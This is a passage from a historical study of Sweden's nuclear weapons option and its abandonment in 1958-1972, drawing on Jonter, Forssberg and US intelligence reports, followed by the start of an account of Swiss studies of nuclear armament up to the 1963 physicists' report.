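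FOA and AB Atomenergi met in October 1960 to discuss funding. Harry Brynielsson, the company's managing director, questioned whether it should bear the whole 60 million kronor for a reprocessing plant that would serve both civil and military needs. Magnusson, FOA's head of physics, replied that the armed forces were unlikely to pay 60 million either, although FOA could find money for a pilot project. Neither man opposed the plant itself. Brynielsson also said that Sweden had no civil need for its own heavy-water plant for the time being. It could buy heavy water for peaceful use much more cheaply from the United States, so weapons were the only reason to build the plant.

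Meanwhile, the armed forces were asking FOA questions that had little to do with protection. The army administration had commissioned the aircraft maker SAAB to study a ground-based missile that could carry a nuclear warhead, and FOA supplied data for the study. FOA also answered questions from the army's commander about nuclear artillery.

In May 1961 a working party under the Supreme Commander drafted a paper called *Swedish nuclear armaments*, partly as the basis for a possible presentation to politicians. The working party wanted to keep freedom of action within protective research while preparing for production. It believed that Sweden already knew enough to make a crude first weapon if it had the fissile material. It did not expect series production before the end of the 1960s, because that depended on the civil reactors.

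### The device group of 1962 and the cost memorandum of 1965

The nuclear device group, made up of officers and experts, started work in June 1961. In February 1962 it proposed postponing the decision while preparing for rapid acquisition. FOA was closely involved but did not run the group. Jonter calls the group's report the most thorough study of a Swedish weapon up to that time.

The group planned for 100 tactical weapons and costed three versions. The programme would cost 1,115 million kronor with a purpose-built reactor and attack aircraft as carriers, 1,812 million with the Marviken reactor and missiles, and 1,988 million with Marviken and a mixture of aircraft, missiles and submarines. It would take about 5 per cent of the defence budget if Sweden did the work between 1965 and 1975, or 2.7 per cent if it spread the work out to 1980. The group thought the armed forces could afford this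 without serious cuts elsewhere. It rejected buying weapons abroad because that would compromise Sweden's non-alignment.

The device group also held that Sweden should end its preparations and destroy the plants if the great powers agreed to ban nuclear weapons, but that the Swedish forces should otherwise have the weapons. Such an agreement was unlikely. Erlander's committee had tied the decision to international developments too, but it had left open whether Sweden should have the weapons.

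In the late 1950s FOA had planned for a first weapon in 1966. Because the civil reactor programme was late, the group now expected it in 1972. Sweden could cut the delay to two or three years by ordering inspection-free heavy water almost at once.

The last of FOA's main studies came in 1965, when the Supreme Commander was preparing a new defence plan. A memorandum for that plan estimated the cost of 100 weapons, with carriers, testing and development, at 1,950 million kronor. A 1963 calculation had come to 2,200 million, but much of the difference arose because the memorandum left out interest and repayments. The memorandum assumed a reactor built only for weapons plutonium. It estimated five and a half years from a decision to production, down from seven in 1963, and attributed the shorter time to rapidly growing knowledge about nuclear energy. The defence plan did not request nuclear weapons.

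An estimate of five and a half years does not fit the journalist Christer Larsson's claim that Sweden was six months from a bomb in 1965. It also does not support Jonter's figure of two years or less, though the memorandum concerned a full programme of 100 weapons, and a crash effort to make a single device might have gone faster.

### What Sweden still lacked

By the mid-1960s FOA and AB Atomenergi had studied every step from uranium ore to a weapon. Jonter's reports show that they had built very little of what only a weapons programme needed.

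| Link in the chain | What Sweden had studied or tested | What it had by the mid-1960s |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium | Extraction from shale, since the 1940s | A plant at Ranstad, in test operation from 1965 |
| Reactor for weapons plutonium | Eight reports by AB Atomenergi, 1958–64 | None ordered |
| Inspection-free heavy water | A pilot plant at Kvarntorp, abandoned in 1961 | Roughly half of what a programme needed |
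| Reprocessing plant | A costed preliminary project, April 1962 | A plot of land on the west coast |
| Plutonium metal | Laboratory work with about a gram at a time | Several hundred grams, borrowed abroad |
| Delivery system | Aircraft, missiles and torpedoes | No finished carrier |

The reprocessing plant was probably the most serious gap, because every choice of reactor depended on it. AB Atomenergi planned to build it at Sannäs, near the Norwegian border, for 116 million kronor, with running costs of 21 million a year. It would have produced up to 270 kilograms of plutonium annually, far more than the 40 kilograms a year that FOA had discussed for weapons in the late 1950s. The company's engineers meant to recycle the plutonium as reactor fuel, but they found that a plant had to be very large to be economic, and the device group did not expect the civil programme to need one before 1975.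 Sweden also had a share in a joint European plant at Mol in Belgium, which made a national one hard to justify on civil grounds. *Swedish nuclear armaments*, drafted by officers, warned in 1961 that if Sweden waited to learn from the Belgian plant, its own could not be ready before 1968 or 1969.

How much heavy water Sweden had for weapons depended partly on what counted as inspection-free. In 1959 it held 36 tonnes, 10 from Norway and 26 from the United States. The company had bought the American water without specific restrictions on its use, but according to Jonter, using it for weapons would have violated the two countries' 1956 co-operation agreement. A few years later the defence staff counted 50 tonnes of inspection-free heavy water in a memorandum and said that a weapons programme would need 50 more. The staff doubted that Norway could supply all of it but still thought Sweden could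 get it without undue delay.

The two civil reactors did not provide a source of weapons-grade plutonium either. Ågesta started in 1963 without the equipment for the frequent fuel changes needed to produce it. The device group had preferred Marviken, but the planners soon leaned towards running that reactor on imported enriched uranium, which would have given the supplier the right to inspect the reactor.

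The delivery system was the least difficult of the missing parts. The device group thought engineers could easily adapt the A 32 Lansen, an attack aircraft already in service, and it hoped to use the planned Viggen later. Jonter (2019) says the aircraft would have needed further technical development. SAAB had worked on a bomber meant to carry nuclear weapons, but the project ended in 1957, a year before parliament voted on protective research.

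FOA held little nuclear material. The official registers, which Jonter checked, show 10 grams of plutonium up to 1959 and about 600 grams between 1960 and 1968. The plutonium was on loan from another European country. The registers also show 20 kilograms of natural uranium for the 1960s but no heavy water. Records became detailed only in 1956, so the earlier figures are less certain. The 1958 device programme had called for 10 kilograms of weapons plutonium by 1965, and FOA never held a tenth of that.

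### Did FOA break the rules?

In articles published in 1985–86, Larsson accused a small circle of ministers, officers and researchers of deceiving parliament and even part of the government. He claimed that FOA had done design work and produced plutonium against parliament's instructions, using weapons-grade material. Forssberg, the government's investigator, rejected nearly all of this in 1987. He found that FOA had followed the government's rules, and that the government knew what the research contained and had kept parliament informed. He wrote that FOA had never used more than half a kilogram of plutonium, and that none of it was weapons-grade by FOA's own criteria at the time.

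Forssberg had full access to FOA's archive, including papers that stayed secret until 1995. His conclusion also depends on a generous reading of the 1958 decision. He wrote that an "important secondary motive" of the research until 1968 was to preserve Sweden's freedom to make nuclear weapons, and that parliament had accepted some design work even after 1958. He headed the Defence Department's legal secretariat, so he was judging his own department's conduct.

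Jonter had most of the papers Forssberg had and agrees with much of this account. He thinks Larsson went much too far, and he confirms the half-kilogram figure from the registers. He adds that a parliamentary committee had the right to read the secret papers, although most members of parliament never saw them. But he also compares the wording of the 1960 directive with what FOA did, which he says Forssberg never does in detail. He concludes that FOA overstepped the limit on a few occasions. His main example is the set of plutonium studies that AB Atomenergi produced for FOA in 1960, which gave technical details of each stage of production and the costs.

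The dates weaken that example. FOA ordered the studies in September 1959, and the most important report is dated 28 April 1960, a week before the directive. Haeffner's factory study came out on 20 June, after the directive but before the budget year to which it applied. Jonter's later report on AB Atomenergi contains a better example. On 13 April 1961, with the ban in force, FOA extended the company's assignment to cover weapons-grade plutonium from Marviken. The company's September report included a rough estimate of production costs. The report is hard to describe as anything other than technical and economic information for manufacture.

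Jonter considers two defences of FOA. The first is that it was acting for the Supreme Commander, whom the directive did not bind. The second is that the directive banned only *research* aimed at producing such information, so FOA's staff could do protective research and then, in a separate role, use the results to advise on production. He replies that either defence would make the limit pointless, since anyone could avoid it by changing the client or the label. This is a fair criticism of the government, which wrote the rule and must have known about the work, but it does not quite show that FOA broke the rule. The first defence is the more plausible, because the Supreme Commander was preparing a major plan for 1962 and needed the figures.

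Anders Fröman, a former FOA scientist who helped to declassify the files, corrected technical misunderstandings in a draft of Jonter's report. He did not accept all of Jonter's conclusions, and objected especially to the analysis of protective research. Fröman knew the laboratories first-hand and had written about FOA's nuclear research himself, so his disagreement is a reason for some caution about Jonter's verdict. However, Jonter acknowledges the disagreement without giving Fröman's reasons, so it cannot settle whether the verdict is right.

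From the budget year 1962/63, FOA's instructions no longer contained the ban. Forssberg thought the wording had been hard to reconcile with freedom of action and stricter than what parliament decided in 1958. Jonter doubts this, because if the 1958 decision had been that permissive, the Social Democratic committee and the defence minister would have had no reason to call for wider research a year or two later. He suspects that ministers quietly dropped the ban because they did not dare to ask parliament for a wider mandate while opposition to the weapon was growing. Neither found a document that gives the government's reason. Forssberg adds that the research did not change much afterwards. If he is right, the ban had not been limiting FOA's work.

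### What "protective" did in practice

Jonter wrote in 2019 that protective research served in practice as "a cover" for technical preparations. That seems right for planning and calculation, since the label let the government fund reactor comparisons and cost estimates that it could not easily have defended under another name. FOA staff could be candid about this abroad. In a conversation recorded in January 1963, Glenn Seaborg, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, asked Jan Rydberg, FOA's nuclear chemist, whether Sweden planned to make nuclear weapons. Rydberg said that there was no such programme, but that protective research was producing knowledge that would be useful if Sweden decided to acquire them. Officials were more reserved at home, where the government's 215-page account of its atomic energy policy, published in 1970, included 16 lines on the possibility of a weapon.

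But the limit also restrained the work, and the best evidence comes from the people who wanted it removed. The device group complained in 1962 that FOA could study some details of design only partially under the protective programme, and asked the government to remove the restrictions step by step. In March 1965 the chiefs of staff still found freedom of action too vague for rational planning. They wanted permission for project planning, design work and stockpiling heavy water. Two months later the regional commanders heard that construction work and storage would cost 50 million kronor. Officers would hardly have made these requests if the work had already been under way in secret.

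Protective research limited the plutonium available to FOA's laboratories and the work they were permitted to do, but most of the gaps in the production chain resulted from decisions about money and energy. No directive forbade AB Atomenergi to build a reprocessing plant or a heavy-water plant. The company did not build them because it had too little civil use for them and neither it nor the armed forces would pay.

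In 1958 FOA expected a prototype about seven years after a decision to go ahead. In 1965, after seven years of protective research, its estimate was still five and a half years, which suggests that waiting had achieved little for supporters of the weapon. Swedish scientists had learned a great deal, but the reactor and the reprocessing plant accounted for most of the estimate, and neither was any closer. A hedging policy would have spent money on shortening that time. The government instead paid for knowledge, which kept the question open without bringing Sweden much nearer to a weapon.

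When the Supreme Commander's staff asked in late 1965 for research that would prepare for production, the government refused. FOA had applied for 6 million kronor and received 3 million, for such things as long-term defence planning. Nuclear weapons accounted for 26.5 per cent of FOA's research in 1965/66 and 20 per cent two years later. At a planning conference in March 1967, FOA's managers agreed to concentrate on protection in the narrow sense. By then some of their staff were using their knowledge of nuclear weapons to advise the Swedish delegation at the disarmament talks in Geneva.

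## How Sweden gave up the option, 1961–1972

### Erlander's private answer

Tage Erlander supported Swedish nuclear weapons in the early 1950s. In December 1957 he told his foreign minister, Östen Undén, that he had favoured tactical nuclear weapons for the Swedish forces but was now almost against them. Undén recorded the conversation in his diary, which Jonter (2020) quotes in *スウェーデンと原爆* ("Sweden and the atomic bomb", in Japanese). According to Jonter, Erlander told Undén in 1961 that acquiring nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable and reduce both national and international security.

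Undén's diary is not a neutral source, because he wanted to hear this. He had circulated a memorandum against the weapon to other ministers, and he thought a Swedish bomb might provoke a preventive Soviet strike. But Erlander's memoirs also support this account. Erlander wrote that he "needed considerable years of reading, discussing and thinking" to reach a position that satisfied him.

He then did not declare that position, even to other leading Social Democrats. He wanted his own party, the Liberals and the Centre Party to agree, and he could not easily have brought them together if he had openly taken a side. In late 1959 Olof Palme, the secretary of his party committee, who would succeed him as prime minister ten years later, had found a compromise, which was to widen protective research and postpone the decision. The Liberals and the Centre Party took similar positions within days.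 Jonter regards this as the turning point, because from then on only the Conservatives backed the Supreme Commander.

Erlander's conviction was not binding, however. In the 1962/63 budget year, the first to begin after his 1961 conversation with Undén, the government stopped forbidding FOA to gather technical and economic information for making weapons. Judged by its research rules, Sweden would have seemed to be moving towards a bomb.

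### The view from Washington

The US State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research followed the Swedish debate. Burr recounts in *Questions Pondered by State Department Intelligence in Recently Declassified Reports* that in 1957 the bureau thought Sweden likely to develop nuclear weapons within ten years. By the 1960s its reports to the Secretary of State, signed by its director, Thomas Hughes, mostly described a government looking for reasons to wait.

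On 12 August 1963 Sweden signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground. The government declared when it signed that it remained free to acquire nuclear weapons. Swedish officers thought the treaty did nothing for Sweden, because the Soviet Union could still use underground tests to perfect small weapons, the kind it would most probably use to threaten Sweden. *Sweden Still Faces Question of Nuclear Weapons* (Hughes, 1963) reports that Erlander replied to them two weeks later. He said that Sweden could not take American or British weapons without violating its neutrality policy, so it would have to make its own, and that it did not need to decide until the civil nuclear programme was further along. Hughes expected the Social Democratic leaders to use the slow construction of the reactors as an excuse to postpone the decision again and keep the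 question off the agenda of their 1964 party congress.

Erlander was still making the 1956 argument in 1963, although he had privately decided against the bomb. Hughes doesn't seem to have known that. Burr, who dates the decision to 1961, thinks American intelligence may have been unaware of it. The reports are therefore good evidence of how Erlander delayed but weaker evidence of why. Hughes attributed the delay to party politics. The government was already in a minority in the lower house and would have fallen if it had lost a few more seats there, and opposition to the weapon was strongest on its own left wing. Even if the international situation grew much worse, he thought, Erlander might invite the other three non-communist parties into a coalition before he risked a weapons programme.

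Hughes (1966), in *Nuclear Weapons Question Continues to Plague Swedish Government*, wrote more bluntly that the government accepted the military's case on security grounds but had put off acting on it "principally for political reasons". Its usual excuse for delay was becoming less convincing because Swedish reactors would be producing significant amounts of plutonium by the early 1970s. A few Social Democrats had left the party over the issue in the early 1960s and helped to found a splinter group, which had since disappeared. The leadership now feared larger losses to the Communists.

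If Erlander meant what he told Undén, he did not accept the military's case even on security grounds. But outside observers could not tell whether he was undecided or waiting for others to come round to his view, because he would have behaved in much the same way in either case. He probably intended this ambiguity. Hughes also reported that Erlander had repeatedly said Sweden would acquire nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union placed its own in Finland. Nobody outside Erlander's confidence could know whether he still meant it, but it served as a warning to Moscow either way.

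### The Supreme Commander asks for less

Swedlund's successor as Supreme Commander, Torsten Rapp, presented a new defence plan in 1965. In it he called the nuclear decision a political matter and asked only for money to continue research.

In May 1965, however, Hughes reported in *Swedish Military Chief Seeks Appropriation for Nuclear Weapons in Next Budget* that Rapp was said to have asked for authority to include the cost of acquiring the weapons in the next defence budget. He took this for the latest move in a military propaganda campaign. Jonter, who worked from Swedish records, is more reliable here, because he cites a memorandum, approved by Rapp, that left any request for weapons out of the plan. The two accounts may have a common origin. That same month Rapp's regional commanders heard the estimate for construction and storage, and someone could easily have described this to the Americans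 as the start of acquisition. Hughes also thought that research had probably increased, based on remarks by Erlander in parliament and by a defence official in private, but the Swedish budget for that year planned for research on the same scale as before.

Rapp still wanted the weapon, and in 1966 he sought money to plan for production, which the military said would cut the time to a crude tactical weapon from seven years to three or four. The government had already turned down FOA's plan for similar work in its 1966 budget, and Jonter, writing with hindsight, treats that refusal as the point at which Sweden abandoned the bomb in practice. In July 1966 Hughes still expected ministers to authorise the planning sooner or later if no effective international controls appeared. He was right that nobody had made a final decision. In March 1967 the defence minister, Sven Andersson, still said that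 Sweden had its freedom of action, though by then Denney (1967), in *Swedish Decision to Cut Military Spending Causes Defense Review*, judged a Swedish weapon more remote than ever.

In 1968 Parliament formally decided against nuclear weapons, as the Defence Committee of 1965 had advised. The committee had argued that an attacker would have to reckon with nuclear retaliation even though Sweden had no nuclear weapons of its own. Sweden signed the NPT on 19 August that year and ratified it in January 1970. The Commission on Neutrality Policy later concluded that the committee's reasoning placed Sweden under the nuclear umbrella in much the same way as its neighbours, two of which were NATO members.

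### What the delay contributed

Erlander caused only part of the delay. Jonter's 2020 paper traces the outcome ultimately to the early decision to put the weapons work inside the civil energy programme, which proved slower and technically harder than expected. Erlander's postponements coincided with the reactor delays, and each made the other easier to excuse.

Opponents of the weapon used the time to build support. Swedish newspapers and magazines printed nearly 3,000 articles on the subject between 1954 and 1959, and unions, churches and temperance societies joined the campaign that Thorsson and the Action Network had begun. Opinion turned against the weapon in the polls Jonter reports. In 1957, 40 per cent of Swedes favoured nuclear weapons, 36 per cent opposed them and 24 per cent were unsure. In 1965 the figures were 17, 69 and 14, and in 1967 support stood at 19 per cent and opposition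 at 73. Jonter does not give the wording of the questions, and people may well answer a question about tactical weapons for defence differently from one about atomic bombs. But wording alone probably doesn't explain the 33-point rise in opposition between 1957 and 1965. In net terms, 23 of those points came from supporters and 10 from the undecided.

The polls do not show why people changed their minds. Campaigning is one explanation. Hughes offered another in 1966, writing that Swedes had come to think a Soviet attack less likely and saw less need for stronger defences. Both processes took years, so both support the view that waiting helped, but Swedish opponents of the bomb could take credit only for the effect of their campaigning.

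The delay also gave Swedish officers time to change their minds. Under the doctrine of massive retaliation, a nuclear power would answer an attack by devastating the enemy's territory at the start of a war. The Kennedy administration moved away from this doctrine in the early 1960s, and Swedish planners began to imagine a smaller role for nuclear weapons, with their use depending on the circumstances. In February 1962 the device group still wanted the forces to have nuclear weapons unless the great powers banned them, and in August 1963 Hughes reported that Sweden's military authorities were unanimous in thinking them necessary. But by 1965 Rapp was asking for research money. If parliament had ordered weapons in 1958, production would have been close by the time the officers' enthusiasm faded.

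It probably also helped that nobody was publicly defeated. In 1965 Hughes remarked that the leaders of the four non-communist parties had never allowed a decisive parliamentary vote on the question. The Conservatives could therefore drop the weapon without having lost a vote on it, and Social Democrats who had wanted it never had to vote against their own party. The evidence is circumstantial. The best is the small split of the early 1960s, which happened even though the leadership was doing everything it could to avoid a choice. An open decision would presumably have cost the party more members.

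Finally, waiting gave Sweden a treaty to join, and Swedish diplomats had spent the 1960s working for something like it. In October 1961 Undén proposed to the UN General Assembly a "non-nuclear club" of states that would promise not to make nuclear weapons, acquire them or store them for others. That December the Assembly adopted a resolution based on his plan and asked governments for their terms. Sweden answered in February 1962 that it would join a nuclear-free zone covering as much of Europe as possible, including the non-nuclear states of central and northern Europe, if the nuclear powers agreed to stop testing. The following month it took a seat on the new disarmament committee in Geneva, where Alva Myrdal, a sociologist and diplomat, led Sweden's work.

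Hughes thought in 1966 that the Social Democratic leaders would eagerly sign any effective agreement on testing and production as "a way out" of their dilemma. His forecast that they would otherwise give in and authorise planning is the closest thing to contemporary evidence that the treaty mattered, but he probably didn't know Erlander's real view, which weakens it. The NPT also gave Sweden much less than it had asked for, since it did not stop nuclear tests and left the nuclear powers with their weapons. Sweden signed anyway, which suggests that by 1968 the government cared more about having a respectable occasion to renounce the weapon than about the treaty's terms.

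### Causes that owe less to the delay

American policy is the most serious rival explanation. In 1960, after discussions that included President Eisenhower, the United States decided to discourage Sweden from acquiring nuclear weapons and to be ready to help it, through NATO or the UN, against an isolated Soviet attack. Jonter found no evidence that Washington ever told the Swedish government about the decision to help. But Swedish officers, who were in close contact with their American counterparts, seem to have expected this help, and Sweden had come to rely on American missiles. Expected help cannot be the whole explanation, since Swedlund had counted on Western bombing in 1954 and still wanted nuclear weapons.

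Cheap American fuel made a Swedish weapon more expensive by drawing the civil nuclear programme away from heavy-water reactors. At the end of the 1950s the United States cut the price of enriched uranium, on condition that buyers did not use it for weapons. This made light-water reactors, which need enriched uranium, more attractive than Sweden's heavy-water design. In 1963 Rydberg of FOA asked Seaborg whether the price had a political purpose. Seaborg denied it, but said that the United States took an extremely negative view of a Swedish bomb. From 1965 Sweden's civil programme went ahead without regard to military needs. Sweden could still have built a separate reactor for weapons, but the civil programme would no longer have shared the cost.

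The armed services also wanted to protect their budgets. The army and the navy feared that most of the nuclear money would go to the air force, and the air force feared for its new fighter. The device group had argued in 1962 that the forces could afford the weapons, but the services evidently did not believe this or did not want to test it. Their rivalry helps to explain why Rapp asked for less, but it does little to explain why the politicians had refused FOA's requests for design money since 1959, when the officers were still united.

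The effect of these causes also depended partly on the delay. Cheap fuel could undermine the weapons plan because nobody had yet ordered a reactor for it. If one had been half built in 1960, Sweden would have had to weigh American objections against the money already spent and a defence plan that relied on the reactor. Jonter names a combination of causes, among them public opposition, the conflict between civil and military aims, and American policy, and finds it hard to imagine the reversal without Erlander's skilful management. The evidence fits that judgement, but the American pressure would have existed under any prime minister.

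### If parliament had voted in 1958

If the Conservatives had forced a yes-or-no vote on the weapon itself in July 1958, it could in theory have passed. Slightly more Swedes favoured the bomb than opposed it, the Liberals had been fairly sympathetic, some leading Social Democrats wanted it, and FOA had its device programme ready.

A proposal to acquire nuclear weapons would probably have been voted down, though many of those voting no would have meant "not yet". The Liberals and the Centre Party thought any decision premature. Undén was opposed, and Erlander nearly so, if his diary is accurate. Thorsson's federation would have fought the proposal in public.

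Such a no would have changed little in the laboratories. FOA had written its protection programme for this outcome, with most of the same staff, so Sweden's latent capability would have kept growing. The politics would have been harder, because the Conservatives would have had a grievance to raise in every election and every crisis with the Soviet Union, and no treaty would have settled the question for another ten years. The no would probably still have held, since opinion later swung so far against the weapon. On this reading, the delay made renunciation easier but not much more likely.

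Postponement mattered most if a vote in 1958 would have produced a narrow yes. Sweden would then have ordered a reactor and a reprocessing plant, the parts of the production chain that it never acquired. Parliament could still have cancelled them, because the plutonium would not have been ready before 1965, and by then only 17 per cent of the public supported the weapon. But several hundred researchers, two expensive plants and a defence plan would have depended on the programme continuing. A yes was less probable than a no in 1958, perhaps much less, but it would have been far harder to reverse, and Erlander avoided that risk by postponing the vote.

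### What Sweden dismantled

After the 1968 decision, FOA stopped its work on weapon design and moved people and equipment into research on materials. In 1970 its department of nuclear chemistry became a department of materials research. By the end of the budget year 1971/72, FOA had shut down the plutonium work at Ursvik, and the Swedish Radiation Protection Institute had inspected the decontaminated laboratories. The department responsible for protective research took a new name that translates roughly as "atomic protection engineering", and its share of FOA's budget fell from 22 per cent in 1968/69 to 15 per cent by January 1972.

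FOA expanded its research on the blast and heat of nuclear explosions, and continued to study foreign weapons so that the armed forces could judge the threat. Many of its weapons researchers turned to disarmament, and FOA experts helped to draft a treaty proposal that Sweden presented in Geneva in 1983. A disarmament delegation needed the knowledge they had gained while keeping the option open, and that knowledge, unlike a laboratory, could not be dismantled. Johan Wennstrom has since argued that Sweden should resurrect the 1960s programme. The archives still hold its reports, but Sweden has none of the plants.

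The materials were easier to get rid of. FOA had used about 0.7 kilograms of plutonium over the whole programme, and the registers for 1974 list two grams. The NPT still allowed FOA to acquire more nuclear material for other research, and in 1971, a year after Sweden ratified the treaty, FOA obtained 81 grams of uranium-235 enriched to 93 per cent. This was far too little for a weapon, and FOA kept it only until 1972. The last two grams of plutonium eventually went to the physics department at Uppsala University, and most of the uranium went to the nuclear research centre at Studsvik. FOA poured its seven kilograms of heavy water down the drain.

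Many years later Sweden reportedly also sent plutonium to the United States. If so, almost none of it could have been FOA's, because FOA had so little left on its registers. It more likely came from other Swedish nuclear research.

The Nuclear Power Inspectorate planned to submit Jonter's history of the programme to the IAEA as part of Sweden's declaration under the Additional Protocol. It also commissioned him to develop a model, based on the same research, that the IAEA could use when investigating other states. His account has a gap because some of FOA's files remained secret. They contain information that Sweden, as a party to the NPT, must not make public.

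## Switzerland studies without deciding, 1957–1969

While Swedish ministers argued over what FOA's laboratories should be allowed to study, Switzerland had no comparable institution. Swiss officers spent those years asking the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, for permission to find out whether they could have a nuclear weapon, and the cabinet usually responded by commissioning another study. Until 1969 it neither ordered a weapon nor ruled one out.

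### A secret commission and a public declaration

In December 1955 the finance minister, Hans Streuli, told the ministers who dealt with defence that Switzerland would be much stronger if it could use tactical atomic weapons itself. Cerutti writes that the Military Department was receptive because officers' associations had been making similar proposals. Streuli later advised Paul Chaudet, the military minister, to sound out Sweden.

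A commission on acquiring nuclear weapons first met on 29 March 1957. Stussi-Lauterburg (1996), in *Historical Outline on the Question of Swiss Nuclear Armament*, a history from inside the federal administration, lists its members. Louis de Montmollin, chief of the General Staff, ran it with four other officers. The civilians were the foreign ministry's lawyer, Bindschedler; the government's delegate for atomic energy and his deputy; and the director of Reaktor AG. Montmollin declared the matter secret and forbade members to discuss it with anyone he had not authorised.

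The commission finished that autumn. It was meant to study the possibility of making atomic weapons in Switzerland, but it considered only the military and political side and agreed unanimously that the army needed them. Nobody had yet worked out whether Switzerland could build them, whereas Sweden's FOA had already produced three technical studies.

Chaudet's department sent the study to the cabinet on 31 May 1958. Under pressure from their opponents, the ministers announced a policy before discussing the study. On 18 May Fritz Giovanoli, a Social Democratic member of parliament, had launched a committee for a complete ban on nuclear weapons. His party was split, and 35 Social Democratic and trade union leaders came out against him on 10 June. Later that month 53 Geneva pastors and professors warned the authorities against the weapons. The cabinet banned an international meeting planned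 for 5 July in Basel, which the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the theologian Karl Barth were due to attend.

On 27 June the justice minister, Markus Feldmann, demanded that the government take a position and publish it. Chaudet complained that he had been trying for four months to get the cabinet's military delegation to meet. The president suggested discussing the matter right after the holidays, but Feldmann refused to wait. According to his diary, he wanted to be able to ask the weapon's opponents whether they were for national defence, yes or no. The statement, which kept the Swiss option open for eleven years, thus began largely as a move in a domestic quarrel.

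In its declaration of 11 July, the cabinet said that the army needed the most effective weapons, including atomic ones. This sounded like a decision, but the cabinet postponed one by telling the Military Department to continue its studies and to submit a report and proposals for parliament in due course. That same month the Swedish parliament did nearly the opposite, paying for research while leaving the question of principle open.

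### Waiting for the monopoly to break

On 7 October 1958 Bindschedler gave the Swedish ambassador a note saying that the Swiss army would receive nuclear weapons only if the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could no longer maintain their monopoly. "The problem thus only arises once this monopoly no longer exists", he wrote.

Sweden's official reason for waiting was that it needed more knowledge, which research could supply. Bindschedler's condition depended on what other governments did, so no Swiss study could fulfil it. This should have made studies politically safer in Switzerland than in Sweden. The condition also made some strategic sense, because a small neutral country would gain little by being the fourth to acquire nuclear weapons but could hardly ignore a neighbour that acquired them. That neighbour was probably West Germany, since Stussi-Lauterburg says that uncertainty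 about German nuclear weapons helped to slow the Swiss down.

Another country could fulfil such a condition at an awkward moment for Switzerland. France exploded its first bomb on 13 February 1960, sixteen months after Bindschedler's note. Taken literally, the monopoly was over. Jakob Annasohn, by now chief of the General Staff, responded a month later by asking for approaches to foreign governments. The cabinet did not draw the same conclusion. In its defence concept of June 1966, by which time China had also tested a bomb, it said that only a further spread of nuclear weapons would force Switzerland to decide. The Swiss treated their condition much as the Swedes treated their date of review. Neither Cerutti nor Stussi-Lauterburg mentions any minister who said how many nuclear powers would be enough to force a decision.

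The note does not establish settled policy, since Bindschedler was reassuring a foreign diplomat and the July declaration contained no such condition. In July 1961, in a report to parliament that Stussi-Lauterburg quotes, the cabinet said that the question would stay open until Switzerland had an opportunity to acquire the weapons on terms that harmed neither its sovereignty nor its neutrality. This was a different condition, which a good commercial offer could in principle have met regardless of who else had the bomb. Under either condition, the timing depended on what foreigners did.

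### How the cabinet held the officers back

On 23 December 1958 the cabinet issued a secret decree instructing the Military Department to study the effects of nuclear weapons and the possibilities of buying them abroad and making them at home, and to step up the search for Swiss uranium. Unlike the Swedish rules, the decree did not prohibit any kind of research. The cabinet relied instead on controls over money and foreign contacts.

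The Military Department had to conduct inquiries abroad in close co-operation with the foreign ministry and in keeping with the policy of neutrality. The finance ministry required any credits for the work to appear separately in the budget, so officers could not start a weapons programme under a general research grant.

Chaudet tested the first control in 1960. He had done nothing with his mandate in 1959, partly because he was reorganising the army. On 21 March 1960, a week after Annasohn's request, he wrote to the foreign minister, Max Petitpierre, proposing approaches to five governments. Switzerland would tell the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union that it was interested in buying nuclear weapons on strictly commercial terms. It would tell France the same, and offer to share the cost of French tests if Swiss observers or experts could take part. It would also offer Sweden money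 for research and trials. As a neutral, Switzerland probably could not have asked only one side, even though its army expected to fight the Soviet Union.

Petitpierre's reply was so sharp that he soon sent a milder version. He argued that other countries would accuse Switzerland of sabotaging the disarmament talks and ridicule it for imitating France. At home, two popular initiatives on nuclear weapons were pending, and people would say that the government was trying to pre-empt the vote. One of the initiatives had 72,795 valid signatures, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Rapport du Conseil fédéral à l'Assemblée fédérale sur l'initiative populaire pour l'interdiction* (1961). He thought the nuclear powers would probably refuse or, worse, that the Soviet Union alone might accept to embarrass the Swiss.

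On 5 April 1960 the cabinet sided with Petitpierre and tightened the decree, so that any approach abroad needed a new cabinet decision. Under the 1958 clause two ministers could have settled the matter, but now Chaudet had to win over a majority of the seven ministers. The historian Peter Braun, whom Cerutti quotes, calls the rule a definitive bolt on the General Staff's ambitions. That is true of foreign purchases, but Petitpierre did not object to further studies or to contact with Sweden. Cerutti also points to changes in the cabinet. Two Social Democrats had joined in December 1959, and Wahlen, an early critic of the bomb, had replaced Feldmann.

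The officers tried again in 1963. Eugen Studer, the deputy chief of staff for planning, pressed for inquiries abroad, and on 4 July Bindschedler endorsed a study that found the possibilities "not encouraging". In October Studer was still recommending a purchase, preferably from France. Bindschedler had argued that a neutral state might have a duty to acquire nuclear weapons, but now he was discouraging steps toward acquiring them. He probably wanted Switzerland to keep the right to acquire them without exercising it, which would also explain why he advised the government in August 1963 not to join the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

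Chaudet fought hard against the treaty too. He argued that by signing, Switzerland would side with three great powers against France and China and so depart from neutrality. Wahlen, by then foreign minister, replied that Sweden had already signed and that the text left Switzerland free to arm. The cabinet needed two meetings before a majority agreed with Wahlen on 23 August. It announced that it naturally kept its freedom to decide on nuclear weapons. In Sweden, by contrast, Hughes reported that the government and public had hoped for a ban on all tests that would open the way to limits on nuclear weapons.

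On 1 April 1962, voters rejected a constitutional ban on nuclear weapons by 537,138 to 286,895. On 26 May 1963, they rejected a proposal to require a popular vote on any acquisition by 451,238 to 274,061. In Cerutti's view, the two results encouraged the officers to persist and practically obliged the cabinet to keep the option open.

### The production report and the price of a Swiss bomb

On 4 April 1963 the General Staff asked three physicists, Paul Schmid, Walter Winkler and Urs Hochstrasser, to find out whether Switzerland could make nuclear weapons itself. They worked as volunteers on top of their normal jobs. Their 58-page report of 15 November, known by its German initials as the MAP report, was the first to examine the science. It came eighteen years after Colonel Frick first asked for a study.

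The physicists found that Switzerland had too few specialists and nowhere to test, whereas Sweden had its empty north and a coastline. They still concluded that the country could probably afford a weapon. They estimated that one made from enriched uranium would cost about 720 million francs over 35 years, and one made from plutonium 2.1 billion over 27 years.

| Proposal | Total in francs | Period | Average per year |
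|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium, 1963 estimate | 720 million | 35 years | 20.6 million |
| Plutonium, 1963 estimate | 2.1 billion | 27 years | 77.8 million |
| Preparatory work, requested April 1964 | 20 million | 3 years | 6.7 million |
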